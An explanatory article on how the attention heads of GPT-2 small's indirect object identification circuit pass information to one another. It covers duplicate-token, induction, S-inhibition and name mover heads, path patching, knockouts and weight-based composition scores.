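# How the attention heads of GPT-2 small's indirect object identification circuit pass information to one another

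## What is the task, and which heads take part?

Indirect object identification (IOI) is the task of completing a sentence with the name that appeared once rather than the one that appeared twice. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the natural next word is "Mary". GPT-2 small, the smallest of the GPT-2 language models OpenAI released in 2019, almost always gets this right, although nobody trained it specifically for this task.

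Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced the behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the components that move information from one place in a text to another. They sorted the 26 into seven classes, according to what each head reads and which later component uses its output. Together the heads form a circuit, a set of components that carries out a particular task. Finding circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a trained network into steps that a person can follow. Wang and colleagues chose IOI because it occurs in real language use and a short, explicit procedure solves it. To their knowledge, nobody had yet tried to explain a natural language-model behaviour end to end on this scale.

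Establishing what information the heads pass to one another is harder than identifying which heads take part. Some information about John has to get from the middle of the sentence to its end. It could be his name, the position where his name first appeared, or both.

### The prompt and the score

GPT-2 reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Five token positions matter in an IOI prompt:

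- IO, the indirect object: "Mary".
- S1, the first mention of the subject: the first "John".
- S1+1, the token after S1: here "went".
- S2, the second mention of the subject: the second "John".
- END, the last token, where the model makes its prediction: "to".

S without a number means the repeated name itself, wherever it stands.

Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates. They drew the names from a list of 100 English first names, and the places and objects from a short list of common words. Each name, place and object is one token long so that positions line up from prompt to prompt. Not every template involves a gift. In one, two people have a long argument, and afterwards one says something to the other.

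Each template comes in two name orders. If A stands for IO and B for S, the Mary and John sentence has the order ABBA, where the last letter is the answer. The BABA order swaps the first two names, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the answer is still "Mary". A model that always repeated the first name in the text would be right on every ABBA prompt and wrong on every BABA prompt, so a high score on a mix of the two orders rules out that shortcut. The swap also moves S1 and S1+1, so S1+1 is "and" in the BABA sentence.

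A language model outputs one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. Since every token shares that sum, the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. The standard score for IOI is the logit difference, which is the logit of IO minus the logit of S at END. A positive value means the model gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. Wang and colleagues measured a mean of 3.56 across 100,000 prompts, and GPT-2 small gave IO the higher probability in 99.3% of cases. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

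On the same prompts, the mean probability of IO was 49%, so about half of the probability went to other words. The logit difference compares only the two names, so a component that raises both equally doesn't change it, even if that component does a lot to make a name more likely as the next word. The 26 heads therefore explain how GPT-2 small chooses between the two names, but little else about how it continues the sentence.

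### How one head's output reaches another

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network that works on every position separately. Only the heads carry information between positions, so Wang and colleagues concentrated on them and left the MLPs running. Layers and heads are numbered from zero, and head 9.9 is head 9 in layer 9, written L9H9 in some papers.

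Attention heads pass information to one another only through the residual stream, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. In GPT-2 small, the stream is a vector of 768 entries at each token position. It starts as the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding, and every head and MLP reads from it and adds its output to it. That output stays in the stream unless a later component cancels it, so a head in layer 0 can directly affect a head in layer 7. The formal notion of a circuit also comes from this structure. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) treats the model as a graph, with heads and MLPs as nodes and an edge wherever one output can contribute to another. A circuit is a sparse subgraph responsible for a given behaviour.

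Inside a head, Elhage and colleagues separate two jobs. The QK circuit decides which positions the head attends to. The head computes a query from the stream at its own position and a key from the stream at each position up to and including that one, and the better a key matches the query, the more attention that position gets. The OV circuit decides what the head writes when it attends to a position. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set this out in two equations. Leaving out biases and layer normalisation (a rescaling of the stream before each read), they are:

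$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{x_i\, W_{QK}\, x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\; x_j\, W_{OV}$$

Here $x_i$ is the residual stream at position $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is the share of attention that the head at position $i$ gives to position $j$. For each $i$, these shares sum to one. The head adds its output $h_i$ to the stream at position $i$. $W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^{\top}$ combines the head's query and key matrices, and $W_{OV} = W_V W_O$ combines its value and output matrices. The width of a head, $d_h$, is 64 in GPT-2 small, so each head reads from and writes to subspaces of at most 64 dimensions in the 768-dimensional stream. Two heads can therefore easily fail to interact because one writes to a subspace that the other does not read.

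At END, head 9.9's QK circuit puts most of the head's attention on "Mary", and its OV circuit raises the logit of whichever name the head attends to. If the head attended to "John" instead, the same OV circuit would raise the logit of "John".

An earlier head can influence a later one through the later head's queries, keys or values. Elhage and colleagues call these three routes composition, and the IOI circuit uses all of them:

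- Query composition changes what the later head matches against. The S-inhibition heads write at "to", and the queries of the name mover heads at "to" then match the positions of "John" less well.
- Key composition changes how well a position matches a query. The previous-token heads write at "went" that "John" came just before, and this draws the attention of the induction heads to "went".
- Value composition changes what the later head carries away. The duplicate-token heads write at the second "John", and the S-inhibition heads copy the result to "to".

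Queries and keys affect where the later head attends. Value composition can change the content that head moves without changing where it attends, so two heads in a row behave rather like a single head. Elhage and colleagues found that such chains did little in their small two-layer models, but in the IOI circuit one such chain is the main link between the heads that detect the repetition and the heads that act on it.

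Ferrando and colleagues describe a first measure of value composition that uses only the weights. It is the size of the product of the two heads' OV matrices, divided by the sizes of both matrices. A ratio near zero means that the later head hardly reads the directions in which the earlier one writes. A large ratio shows that a connection is available, but experiments on the running model are needed to tell whether the model uses it on an IOI prompt.

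In its last step, the model also reads from the stream, using an unembedding matrix to convert the stream at END into logits. Because the stream is a sum and the conversion is linear, apart from a final layer normalisation, one can calculate each head's own contribution to the logits, called its direct effect. A head has an indirect effect when later heads use its output, and most of the early heads in the IOI circuit matter only in this way.

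### Knockouts and path patching

To knock out a head, Wang and colleagues replaced its output with its average over prompts from the same template with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". This average keeps information about the sentence's grammar but contains nothing about a repeated name. They had tried setting the output to zero, but the results were noisy, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output as a constant. An average over ordinary IOI prompts would have kept some information about the repetition, since each of them repeats a name.

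Path patching is more selective. It tests the route from a sending head to a receiver, for instance from head 8.6 to the queries of the name movers. The model runs on an IOI prompt, but the receiver gets the output that head 8.6 produced on a three-name prompt, while all heads in between keep their original outputs. Everything after the receiver then runs as usual. If the logit difference falls, the route carried information in favour of IO, and if it rises, the route worked against IO. Wang and colleagues started at the logits, found the heads with a large direct effect, then looked for the heads that feed those, and so on back to layer 0. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) later extended the method from single links to any set of paths through a network.

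### The 26 heads

The table lists every head that Wang and colleagues counted, roughly in the order in which information passes through the classes.

| Class | Heads | Acts at | Attends to | Affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | S1+1 | S1 | Keys of the induction heads |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S2 | S1 | Values of the S-inhibition heads (0.10: their keys) |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S2 | S1+1 | Values of the S-inhibition heads (5.8 and 5.9: their keys) |
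| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | S2 | Queries of the name mover heads |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END | IO, more than S1 or S2 | Logits: raise the name attended to |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | END | IO, more than S1 or S2 | Logits: lower the name attended to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 10.1, 10.6, 10.10, 10.2, 11.9, 11.2, 9.7 | END | IO, more than S1 or S2 (10.2 and 11.9: IO and S1 equally; 11.2: more to S1; 9.7: S2) | Logits, mainly after a knockout of the name movers |

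The circuit includes each head only at the position where it acts, so it contains 1.1% of the model's head-position pairs.

Membership in the circuit is less clear-cut than a table suggests. Wang and colleagues added heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 after a separate experiment on the keys of the S-inhibition heads, and they call these heads "fuzzy" because their attention also spreads over other tokens. Head 5.8, for example, gives S1+1 less than a tenth of its attention. Of the eight backup heads, four resemble the regular name movers, two attend equally to IO and S1, one attends more to S1, and one attends to S2 and writes negatively. There are eight because Wang and colleagues kept only those with an effect size above 2%, a cut-off they call arbitrary. A different threshold would have given a circuit of a different size. Whether these 26 heads are enough to explain the behaviour is a separate question.

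Induction heads were known before the IOI work, from the attention-only models of Elhage and colleagues. They usually continue a pattern that has occurred before. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a text that begins with "Nathan and Mary went to the store" and later has a lone "N". GPT-2 confidently predicts "athan" next, because an induction head attends to the token that followed the earlier "N". In the IOI circuit, induction heads attend in the same way from the second "John" to the "went" after the first one. The S-inhibition heads use the induction heads' output as evidence that "John" has come up again and of where it stood before, and the prediction of "went" is irrelevant to the task.

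### Once through the sentence

GPT-2 processes all positions in parallel, one layer at a time, so a head can pass information only to heads in later layers. In the table, the induction heads are in layers 5 and 6, the S-inhibition heads in 7 and 8, and the name movers in 9 and 10. Wang and colleagues give the following account of the Mary and John sentence.

1. At "went", the previous-token heads attend to the first "John" and write into the stream that "John" is the preceding token.
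2. At the second "John", the duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John". They write a signal that this name has occurred before, together with information about where.
3. Also at the second "John", the induction heads have a query that matches positions preceded by "John". Because of step 1, "went" is such a position. The induction heads attend to it and add a second signal to the same effect.
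4. At "to", the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" and copy the signal from there to the end of the sentence.
5. The signal enters the queries of the name mover heads at "to". Their attention to "John" drops, and "Mary" receives most of what they give to the names.
6. The name movers copy "Mary" into the stream at "to", which raises her logit. The negative name movers also attend to "Mary" and lower it, though by less. The backup heads contribute little as long as the name movers are working.
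7. The unembedding matrix converts the stream at "to" into logits, and "Mary" comes out ahead of "John".

Wang and colleagues summarise this as a three-step algorithm that finds the names so far (Mary, John, John), discards any name that occurs more than once, and outputs the remaining name. They assign one main class of heads to each step: duplicate-token heads to the first, S-inhibition heads to the second and name movers to the third. The previous-token and induction heads help with the first step.

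The three steps match the heads only loosely. The circuit produces a signal at S2 and copies it to END, and the copy causes attention to shift. It has no list of names from which to delete "John". None of the seven classes of heads identifies John as the subject of the second clause, although the name of the task suggests that this is necessary. The three steps only require counting names, so they give no answer when both Mary and John appear twice in the text.

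## How does the model notice that a name has been repeated?

The repetition first changes the residual stream at the second "John" (S2). Information from the first "John" (S1) reaches S2 by two routes. Duplicate-token heads carry it there directly. In the other route, previous-token heads carry it from S1 to "went" (S1+1), and induction heads carry it from there to S2.

### Straight back to the first "John"

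If the tokens of the Mary and John sentence are numbered from zero, the first "John" is at position 3 and the second is at position 9. Head 0.1 is in the first layer, so its input at each position is only the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding. At position 9, it forms a query and compares it with the keys at positions 0 to 9. The keys at 3 and 9 come from the same token embedding as the query. If the QK circuit gives a token a high score against itself, nearly all of the head's attention goes to those two positions. Head 3.0 also attends from the second "John" to the first, but earlier heads and MLPs have already changed its input.

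What a first-layer head of this kind writes is easy to approximate. Suppose that all its attention falls on copies of the current token. Its output at position 9 is then roughly

$$h_9 \approx c\,\left(E_{\text{John}} + w_3 P_3 + w_9 P_9\right) W_{OV}, \qquad w_3 + w_9 = 1$$

where $E_{\text{John}}$ is the token embedding of "John", $P_3$ and $P_9$ are the two position embeddings, $w_3$ and $w_9$ are the shares of attention, and $c$ is a scale factor from layer normalisation. If "John" occurred only at position 9, $w_3$ would be zero and the bracket would contain $E_{\text{John}} + P_9$. An earlier "John" adds $w_3(P_3 - P_9)$ and leaves the token term as it was. To this approximation, then, the head registers a repetition purely as a shift in position information.

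GPT-2 small has three first-layer heads that attend to repeated tokens, and they differ in range. Head 0.1's attention falls off exponentially with the distance to the earlier copy. Head 0.5 spreads its attention fairly evenly over all copies, however far back they are. Head 0.10 puts only about a quarter of its attention on repeats, and only on nearby ones.

Of these three heads, 0.5 is missing from the circuit, although its general behaviour fits the class very well. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) inspected every head in GPT-2 small with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a large dictionary. They ranked the features by how much of each one a given head accounts for, and nine of the top ten for head 0.5 concerned duplicate tokens.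 The head's absence from the circuit may be partly an artefact of the search. Path patching into the S-inhibition heads counts only routes that bypass other attention heads, so it would have missed a contribution from 0.5 that went through head 3.0.

The shift in position information also lets later components measure how far back the earlier copy was. *How transformers can compute distances along a curve locally* describes a toy version of a mechanism that GPT-2 appears to use for this. Positions lie along a smooth curve, and over a short stretch the difference between two points on the curve is nearly proportional to the distance between them. Two attention heads compute this difference. To account for the curve's bends, the toy version uses a set of reference points along it, each with a pair of MLP neurons. Both neurons in a pair activate when the current position is near their reference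 point, but one adds the distance to its input and the other subtracts it. Subtracting one neuron's output from the other's cancels the noise they share and leaves the distance. The construction shows that a transformer can compute distances with few parts, but it doesn't show that the calculation matters for IOI.

Some neurons that read this position information can hardly matter for IOI. For example, the activation of neuron 1168 in the first MLP rises with the average distance to earlier copies of the current token, but the neuron seldom activates in the first hundred tokens of a text, and the Mary and John sentence has only 14 tokens.

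Duplicate-token heads respond to a repeated name whatever its grammatical role. In the prompt "Later, John and Mary went to Mary Park. John gave a drink to", the duplicate-token heads at the second "Mary" put a little over half of their attention on the first. When the park is called "Cedar Park" instead, the heads at "Cedar" put almost no attention on "Mary". Across 128 such pairs of sentences, however, giving the park Mary's name lowered the logit difference by only 0.23 on average, so detecting a repeated name is not enough to suppress it at the output.

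### By way of "went"

On the other route, the previous-token heads 2.2 and 4.11 first copy information about "John" into the residual stream at the next word, "went". They do the same at other positions, so the residual stream at "and" holds information about "Mary".

The induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 therefore form a query at the second "John" that matches the key at "went", not the key at "and". In the BABA version of the sentence, where John comes first, the query matches the key at "and" in position 2 instead.

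At position 4, a previous-token head must attend to position 3. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 can do this without precise position embeddings. GPT-2 small has a separate learned vector for each of its 1,024 positions, but averaging these vectors in groups of ten, so that neighbouring positions become identical, hardly changes the two heads' attention patterns. The heads must get precise information about order from somewhere else.

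Head 2.2 seems to find the previous token largely because a head can attend only to its own position and earlier ones. Some early heads spread their attention evenly over all the positions available to them, so their output changes steadily along the text. Head 2.2 uses this information to give later positions higher scores among those nearby. It also lowers the score of any token that matches the current one. At "went", later positions are unavailable and "went" itself scores low, so the preceding token, "John", is the best match.

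Head 2.2 attends to the previous token less sharply than head 4.11 does. In head 2.2, the second most attended distance gets about a third as much attention as the previous token, while in head 4.11 it gets about 1%. Head 4.11 is sharper because it combines the output of 2.2 and several similar heads, and also raises the score of the previous token directly. Head 2.2 may therefore help the induction heads both directly and through 4.11.

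Most of the heads that supply this information about order are not among the circuit's 26 heads. Wang and colleagues' method could easily have missed them. Position information is much the same in all prompts from one template, so it survives the averaging in a knockout, and knocking out a head that supplies only position information has little effect.

Head 4.11's link to induction also shows up outside IOI. Given a prompt to repeat "ninja turtle pirate", GPT-2 small predicts "turtle" after "ninja" with 99% probability. Altering head 4.11's attention so that "pirate" gets the information that "ninja" came just before it, and doubling the head's output, changes the prediction to "pirate" with 65% probability and "turtle" with 26%. This is a single prompt with a strong intervention, but the change is what would be expected from key composition.

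### Patching and removing the heads

Wang and colleagues found these heads by path patching from S2 into the values of the S-inhibition heads. Patching lowered the logit difference significantly for four heads. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 are on the direct route, and heads 5.5 and 6.9 are on the route through "went".

They then patched routes into the keys of the induction heads at S1+1 and identified heads 4.11 and 2.2. They also patched routes into the induction heads' queries at S2, because Olsson and colleagues had described a form of induction in GPT-2 that works through queries. None of the routes into the queries had a significant effect, so the induction heads seem to depend on keys on IOI prompts.

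Wang and colleagues first knocked out every head outside the circuit, which left a logit difference of about 3.1, against 3.56 for the full model. To measure how much the task depends on each class of heads, they removed each class from this isolated circuit and then restored single heads.

| Class | Logit difference with the whole class removed | With only one head of the class left |
|---|---|---|
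| Duplicate-token | 0.60 | 0.1: 1.90; 0.10: 1.66; 3.0: 1.05 |
| Induction | 0.97 | 5.5: 2.12; 6.9: 1.46 |
| Previous-token | 1.31 | 4.11: 2.28; 2.2: 1.75 |

The baseline is slightly uncertain, because another row in Wang and colleagues' table implies 2.62 for the intact circuit. The order of the classes is the same either way.

Neither route can replace the other. The circuit loses about four fifths of its logit difference without the duplicate-token heads, and about two thirds without the induction heads. These losses add up to more than the circuit's entire logit difference, so the two routes can't be making independent contributions that simply add together. One possible reason is that each class also contains heads that help the S-inhibition heads attend to S2. Removing either class would then weaken the transfer of the information written by the other.

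Removing the previous-token heads, 2.2 and 4.11, does somewhat less damage than removing the induction heads. If the induction heads depended entirely on those two, the damage should be equal, so the induction heads probably contribute something that doesn't depend on the previous-token heads.

### Do the heads do the same on random tokens?

IOI prompts all look alike, and a head might attend from one "John" to the other for reasons that have little to do with repetition. Wang and colleagues therefore ran the model on text without meaning. They drew 100 tokens at random from GPT-2's vocabulary and repeated the whole sequence once. On this text they measured three averages for every head:

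- The duplicate score is the attention from a token in the second half to its first copy, 100 positions back.
- The previous-token score is the attention from each token to the one just before it.
- The induction score is the attention from a repeated token to the token that followed its first copy, 99 positions back.

Heads 3.0 and 0.1 were among the three heads with the highest duplicate scores. Heads 4.11 and 2.2 had the two highest previous-token scores. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five with the highest induction scores and among the 20 that contributed most to predicting the next token of the repeated sequence. These heads therefore show the same attention patterns outside the IOI task.

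A head that ranks high on random tokens may also do other things. On ordinary text, Kissane and colleagues found further support for several of the labels. All of the top features of head 4.11 fitted a previous-token head, and eight of the top ten for head 3.0 concerned duplicates. But the top six features for head 0.1 were all variants of "of". Kissane and colleagues admit that inspecting ten features per head is a rough method, and it can miss a role that many small features share. Still, they found only 14 heads out of 144 whose top ten features were all closely related. For most heads, including 0.1, a label like "duplicate-token head" is best read as describing one of possibly several jobs.

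### An induction head used as a pointer

It is odd that the circuit uses induction heads here, because the copying they are known for doesn't help with this task. At the second "John" they raise the logit of "went", but the next word is "gave", and the model doesn't have to predict "Mary" rather than "John" until "to", four tokens later.

The induction heads are useful because their attention depends on the position of the first "John" (S1). They attend to the token after it (S1+1), which moves when S1 moves, so their output can serve as a pointer to S1.

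Wang and colleagues tested this idea on the duplicate-token and induction heads together. First they patched in the outputs of these heads from sentences that altered the position signal. The logit difference fell by at least 88% of the drop that the same change caused in the S-inhibition heads. Then they used sentences with different names in the same places. This time the effect was less than 8% of that drop. For the task, then, these heads matter mostly because of what they write about position. (What exactly "position" means here is a further question, and Kissane and colleagues later tied it to the word "and".)

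*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) describes the duplicate-token heads differently, as writing both the position and the identity of the repeated name. The two accounts are compatible. The formula for a first-layer head contains the token embedding of "John", so the head's output probably carries the name. But the stream at the second "John" already contains "John" without these heads. A later head can read the name there, so replacing the copy from the duplicate-token heads would make little difference.

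### Which checks were missing

Wang and colleagues list several checks they did not have time for. For the duplicate-token heads, they wanted to study how the QK matrix acts on token embeddings, to see whether it works as a collision detector, giving a high score whenever two tokens are the same. They also wanted to confirm that the OV matrix copies information from the position embeddings. For the induction heads, they did not repeat the weight analysis that Elhage and colleagues had carried out on smaller models, or investigate how the pointer works.

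The approximation for first-layer heads gives a reason to expect position information in the output of head 0.1, but it supports no definite conclusion about head 3.0, which reads a more complicated stream. Later analysis of the weights provides some evidence about heads 3.0 and 5.5. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) split each of GPT-2 small's 72 weight matrices into 6,144 components. Each component reads one direction in its input, writes one direction in its output, and is active only on some tokens. They trained the decomposition without labels from the IOI circuit.

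Cao and colleagues found a component of head 3.0's output matrix that is active on repeated names and tokens. In head 5.5, they found a query matrix component that is active on names and a key matrix component that is active on tokens following names. Deleting this pair from the weights suppressed the head's induction pattern, which is direct evidence of how 5.5 finds its target and a stronger test than observing where it attends. The evidence for 3.0 is weaker because the component's activity on repeated names doesn't establish what it writes, so it doesn't show that the head copies position information.

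The explanation is incomplete even for head 5.5. In the Mary and John sentence, both "and" and "went" follow a name. A query for "a name" and a key for "after a name" match equally well at both, so this pair can't explain why the head attends to "went" in particular. Some other signal must identify the name as John. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that a finer decomposition might separate out the more specific signal.

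### The fuzzy heads

The fuzzy heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 help the model reach the right answer through the keys of the S-inhibition heads at S2. They can therefore change how strongly the end of the sentence attends to the second "John" without adding to the information copied from it. Wang and colleagues suggest that these heads amplify the position signal from the other duplicate-token and induction heads. Heads 0.1 and 3.0, the clear duplicate-token heads, had the opposite effect through these keys, so they seem to hurt performance slightly there while helping it much more through the values.

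All three labels rest on attention patterns that are hard to interpret. Head 5.8 gives only a small share of its attention to S1+1, though more than to any other token except the first in the text. Head 5.9 attends to S1+1 and also to tokens before the first mention of the subject. The label "induction heads" describes a tendency in these two heads, and neither appears in Wang and colleagues' random-token results for induction.

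Head 0.10 doesn't stand out in the duplicate test on random tokens either, but this is weak evidence about what it does in an IOI prompt. Wang and colleagues found that, on ordinary web text, 0.10 attends strongly to the current token, and that when this token is a repeated name, the head also attends to the earlier mention. It does so only over short distances. The random sequences contain few names and put every repeat 100 tokens away, whereas the two Johns are six tokens apart.

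A head with a blurred attention pattern can still have a large effect. In the isolated circuit, keeping 0.10 as the only duplicate-token head gives a logit difference of 1.66, compared with 1.05 when only 3.0 is kept. The two fuzzy induction heads matter less. Wang and colleagues tested them after removing the negative name movers, which raises the logit difference to 4.07. Also removing 5.9 lowered it to 3.33, and removing 5.8 instead lowered it to 3.83. None of these three heads is essential for a good score, since a smaller circuit without them or the negative and backup name movers comes within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference.

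### Why head 5.5 and not head 5.1

GPT-2 small has another induction head in layer 5, head 5.1, which is not in the circuit. Kissane and colleagues compared it with head 5.5 to study why models have so many induction heads that seem to do the same thing. The top features of head 5.1 suggested that it mostly continues a pattern only after at least two tokens in a row have repeated, while 5.5 does so after one.

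Kissane and colleagues tested this without the autoencoders. On random tokens with a single repeated token as the prefix, head 5.5 had an induction score of about 0.7, while head 5.1 scored below 0.3. With two or more repeated tokens, 5.1's score rose above 0.7. They then took real examples of long matches from the training distribution and replaced the earlier of the two repeated tokens with a random one, so that only a one-token match remained. 5.1's average induction score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while 5.5 kept a score of 0.43.

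This would explain why 5.1 plays no part in IOI. In the Mary and John sentence, "and" comes before the first "John" and a comma before the second, so only one token matches. In all 15 templates that Wang and colleagues used, in both name orders, the token before S2 differs from the token before S1, so head 5.1 had almost nothing to respond to in any of their prompts. In a text that repeated "and John", it might well attend to the word after the first "John", as 5.5 and 6.9 do.

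## How does the warning reach the heads that choose the name?

By the end of layer 6, the residual stream at the second "John" (S2) contains a signal that this name has appeared before. The model makes its prediction four tokens later, at "to" (END), where the name movers compute their queries. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) carry the signal from S2 to END. Wang and colleagues call them S-inhibition heads because they reduce the name movers' attention to the subject, S.

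At the "to" position, the four heads put an average of 0.51 of their attention on S2. Their output contains information about the position of the first "John" (S1), although they don't attend to S1. They must therefore read that information at S2, where the duplicate-token and induction heads wrote it, and copy it to the "to" position by value composition.

Wang and colleagues tested this by patching routes from earlier heads into the values, keys and queries of the S-inhibition heads. Routes into the values had the largest effects. Routes into the keys, including those from the fuzzy heads, had smaller effects, and routes into the queries had no significant effect.

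### Changing where the name movers attend

The attention formula shows why the signal has to be at "to". Leaving out biases and layer normalisation, the ratio between a name mover's attention to "Mary" and its attention to the first "John" is

$$\frac{A_{\text{END},\,\text{IO}}}{A_{\text{END},\,\text{S1}}} = \exp\left(\frac{x_{\text{END}}\, W_{QK}\,(x_{\text{IO}} - x_{\text{S1}})^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

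"Mary" and the first "John" come before the second "John" and can't receive information from it, so $x_{\text{IO}}$ and $x_{\text{S1}}$ would be the same if the sentence continued with "Paul gave a drink to" instead. The repetition can affect this ratio only through $x_{\text{END}}$, which supplies the query.

Since $x_{\text{END}}$ is a sum, an S-inhibition head with output $h$ multiplies the ratio by $\exp\left(h\, W_{QK}\,(x_{\text{IO}} - x_{\text{S1}})^{\top} / \sqrt{d_h}\right)$. The head shifts the name mover's attention towards "Mary" whenever this factor is greater than one. For this, $h$ only has to lie in a direction that the name mover's QK circuit reads, and match "Mary" better than the first "John" in that direction. It doesn't have to raise the logit of "Mary" or lower the logit of "John".

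Wang and colleagues used a looser argument to focus on the queries. The name movers' values seemed to just copy tokens, and "Mary" comes so early that its key probably contains little information about the task. They patched the path from each earlier head to the name movers' queries, using outputs from three-name prompts. Patching head 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 or 8.10 significantly reduced the logit difference. When they patched all four at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

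In this account, the S-inhibition heads influence the answer by changing where later heads attend, and their definition doesn't include directly lowering the logit of "John". However, they were among the heads that directly raised the logit difference after Wang and colleagues knocked out the three name movers.

### Four heads that share one job

Removing all four S-inhibition heads from the isolated circuit leaves a logit difference of 0.24, compared with 0.60 after removing the duplicate-token heads and 0.97 after removing the induction heads. The loss is largest for the S-inhibition heads, as one would expect if both routes into S2 continue through them.

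With only one of the four heads left in place, the logit difference is 1.01 for 8.10, 0.92 for 7.9, 0.86 for 8.6 and 0.43 for 7.3. The four gains over the 0.24 baseline add up to 2.26. The whole class accounts for between 2.4 and 2.9, depending on which of Wang and colleagues' figures for the intact circuit one uses. The heads' contributions are therefore nearly additive, and none of the four is indispensable.

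A method that scores connections one at a time can easily undervalue heads that share a job in this way. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) found that a fast gradient-based estimate gave the S-inhibition heads low scores. Using the estimate to keep only about 6% of the model's connections removed some of these heads. All four remained when the estimate was used to make a larger first selection, which a slower pruning method then narrowed.

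### Finding the channel in the weights

Path patching shows that 8.6 affects the name movers' queries, but not which of the stream's 768 dimensions the signal uses. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, looked for the answer in the weights. They started from pairs of heads that Wang and colleagues had already shown to interact, and measured how well the later head's weights read what the earlier head's weights write. Their measure was the composition score of Elhage and colleagues:

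$$CS(W_1, W_2) = \frac{\lVert W_1 W_2 \rVert_F}{\lVert W_1 \rVert_F \, \lVert W_2 \rVert_F}$$

The Frobenius norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. $W_1$ is the earlier head's OV matrix. $W_2$ is the later head's OV matrix for value composition and its QK matrix for query composition.

With whole matrices, the scores were mostly noise. Pairs of heads that are known to interact did not reliably score higher than an arbitrary pair. Merullo and colleagues therefore split each matrix with the singular value decomposition, which writes it as a sum of simple pieces:

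$$W_{OV} = \sum_{i=0}^{63} s_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each piece, or component, reads one direction of the stream, $u_i$, and writes one direction, $v_i$. Its strength is the singular value $s_i$. The $u_i$ are at right angles to one another, as are the $v_i$. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 components, numbered from zero with the strongest first, so 8.6.2 is the third strongest component of head 8.6.

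A little algebra shows how a whole matrix can hide a strong connection. If $CS_i$ is the composition score of component $i$ alone, then

$$CS(W_1, W_2)^2 = \sum_i p_i\, CS_i^2, \qquad p_i = \frac{s_i^2}{\sum_k s_k^2}$$

The squared score of the whole matrix is a weighted average of its components' squared scores. If all 64 components have equal weight, and 63 of them score 0.1 while one scores 0.4, the whole matrix scores about 0.11, only slightly more than the 0.1 it would score without the strong component.

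The decomposed scores were much clearer. Merullo and colleagues used 9.9 as the receiving name mover and report that using a different one makes little difference. The score of component 8.6.2 with the QK matrix of 9.9 was five standard deviations above the average for head 8.6's components. One or two components also stood out in the other S-inhibition heads.

Merullo and colleagues used the same method to find the link from the duplicate-token head 3.0 to the S-inhibition heads. Two components, 3.0.1 and 3.0.2, scored far higher than the rest. They also ran the model on long sequences of random tokens with some duplicates inserted. Activity along these two components separated repeated tokens from new ones fairly well, so this channel carries information about repetition even when the text contains no names.

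Merullo and colleagues then scored one component, 7.9.6, against every other head in the model. The heads of the IOI circuit stood out more clearly than they had with whole matrices. They present this as finding much of the circuit without running the model, but they chose 7.9.6 because they already knew what head 7.9 does, and they judged by eye which heads stood out. The result is good evidence that the weights contain these connections, and weaker evidence that someone could have found the circuit this way without Wang and colleagues' work.

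### Removing one component at a time

To test whether the model uses these connections, Merullo and colleagues edited its weights. They set one singular value to zero, rebuilt the head's value and output matrices without that component, and ran the edited model on IOI prompts.

They measured the result with an inhibition score, which is head 9.9's attention to IO minus its attention to S1. A score of 1 means all the attention goes to "Mary", and 0 means the two names get equal amounts. The score averaged about 0.7 in the unedited model.

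Removing the component with the highest composition score from a single S-inhibition head generally lowered the inhibition score by 7 to 14%. The edit had little effect on head 7.3, which agrees with the knockouts, where 7.3 also contributed least.

A loss of 7 to 14% is substantial for one component out of 64 in one head out of four. In another experiment, Merullo and colleagues kept only the top-scoring component in each S-inhibition head and removed all the others, and the inhibition score fell from 0.7 to 0.3. When they kept only component 0, the strongest of each head's 64, the score fell to 0.04. A few directions therefore produce almost half of the preference for "Mary", although they are not the directions in which these heads write most strongly. The rest must depend on components that the composition score did not pick out.

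The inhibition score measures attention, so Merullo and colleagues also checked the model's output. They took pairs of minimally different IOI prompts and replaced the channel's activity on one prompt with its activity on the other. This removed 97.5% of the logit difference and changed the prediction to the other name in 35% of cases. A logit difference close to zero leaves many individual predictions unchanged, so the two figures are consistent.

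They ran this test partly because Makelov and colleagues had warned that patching a small subspace can change the output in a misleading way. A direction that Makelov and colleagues had optimised for the task removed 111.5% of the logit difference and changed 45.1% of predictions. The directions from the weights came fairly close to these figures without being fitted to IOI prompts. Scaling just one component also moved 9.9's attention from one name to the other.

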